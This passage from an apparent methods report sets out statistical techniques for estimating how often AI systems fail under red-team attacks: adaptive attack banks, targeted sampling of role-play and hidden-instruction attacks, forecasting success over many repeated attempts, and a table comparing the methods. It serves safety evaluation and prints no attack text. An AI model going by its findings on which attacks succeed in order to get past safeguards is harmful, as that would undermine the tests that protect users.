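where θ is the system's robustness, b is the strength of the attack, and a is how sharply that attack separates strong systems from weak ones. The information from one attempt is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of resisting. An attack that succeeds half the time is therefore about five times as informative as one that succeeds 5% of the time. The lab says adaptive tests can match a fixed test with a third to a half as many items, a figure it carries over from ordinary adaptive testing.

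To use this method, the team must first measure each attack's strength by running it on a panel of other systems. The model also gives each system a single robustness score, which will describe System B poorly if it blocks all role-play attacks but is weak against hidden instructions.

Targeted sampling can make the estimate of an ordinary failure rate more precise without such a scale. Suppose long role-play attacks make up 10% of the sessions the team wants to describe and fail 40% of the time, while all other sessions fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 4.5%. With 60 random sessions, the standard error is 2.7 points. If the team instead runs 26 long role-play attacks and 34 other sessions, then combines the two failure rates with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 200 random sessions.

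The weights must be correct, and the team needs a good idea of where the failures are. One unexpected failure among the 34 other sessions would raise the estimate by 2.6 points. If the team left out one kind of session entirely, weighting could not recover its failure rate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may want to know how often a system will fail over far more attempts than anyone can test. One approach is to repeat each attack many times and extrapolate. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a result by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the share of attacks that succeed at least once in K attempts follows a simple curve:

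−log(success rate after K attempts) ∝ K^(−c)

The exponent c depends on how many attacks have a very small chance of success on each attempt. Suppose 60% of attacks have succeeded at least once after 10 attempts, and 80% after 100. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.51 and 0.22, so the logarithm shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in attempts. The forecast success rate after 1,000 attempts is therefore about 91%.

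The curve can fail where a forecast matters most, because after 100 unsuccessful attempts a team can't tell whether an attack works 1 time in 1,000 or never. If 80% of attacks have worked by then and half of the rest never can, the share that work will never exceed 90%. A team can test the forecast by fitting the curve to the first 100 attempts and then running 1,000 attempts on a few attacks. It can't use the curve for a kind of attack it never tried.

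### Choosing a method

The methods suit different shortages, and some require records that a small team won't have.

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | Human-judged sessions are a random subset of the real ones | Thousands of real sessions and at least 30 human verdicts per system | A failure rate or a difference between systems |
| Partial pooling or power prior | Other systems or versions are comparable | Records of earlier tests | An estimate that depends on a stated prior |
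| Catalytic prior | A simple model is roughly right | Very little | A more stable regression |
| Pretrained generator | Its outside knowledge applies to this system | Many past tasks with real answers | Ideas for tests, or an estimate if past tasks confirm its accuracy |
| Graded outcomes | Scores have a similar shape for both systems | A careful scoring guide | A difference in average harmfulness, and possibly in failure rates |
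| Adaptive attacks | Robustness lies on one scale | A bank of attacks tried on other systems | A ranking of systems |
| Targeted sampling | The team knows how common each kind of session is | Planning before the test | An overall failure rate |
| Forecasting | The fitted curve continues | Many repeated attempts | A provisional estimate for larger numbers of attempts |

For the two-system table, I would start with the graded scores, because the team can score the 120 existing transcripts without running new sessions. Partial pooling also takes little work if the team has kept comparable records of earlier systems. PPI would help only if the team switched to automated attacks, and an adaptive test would first need a bank of measured attacks. If the comparison were still unclear, the team could use its next sessions on the attack types that have already caused failures, running the same number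 on each system and fixing the weights before it starts.
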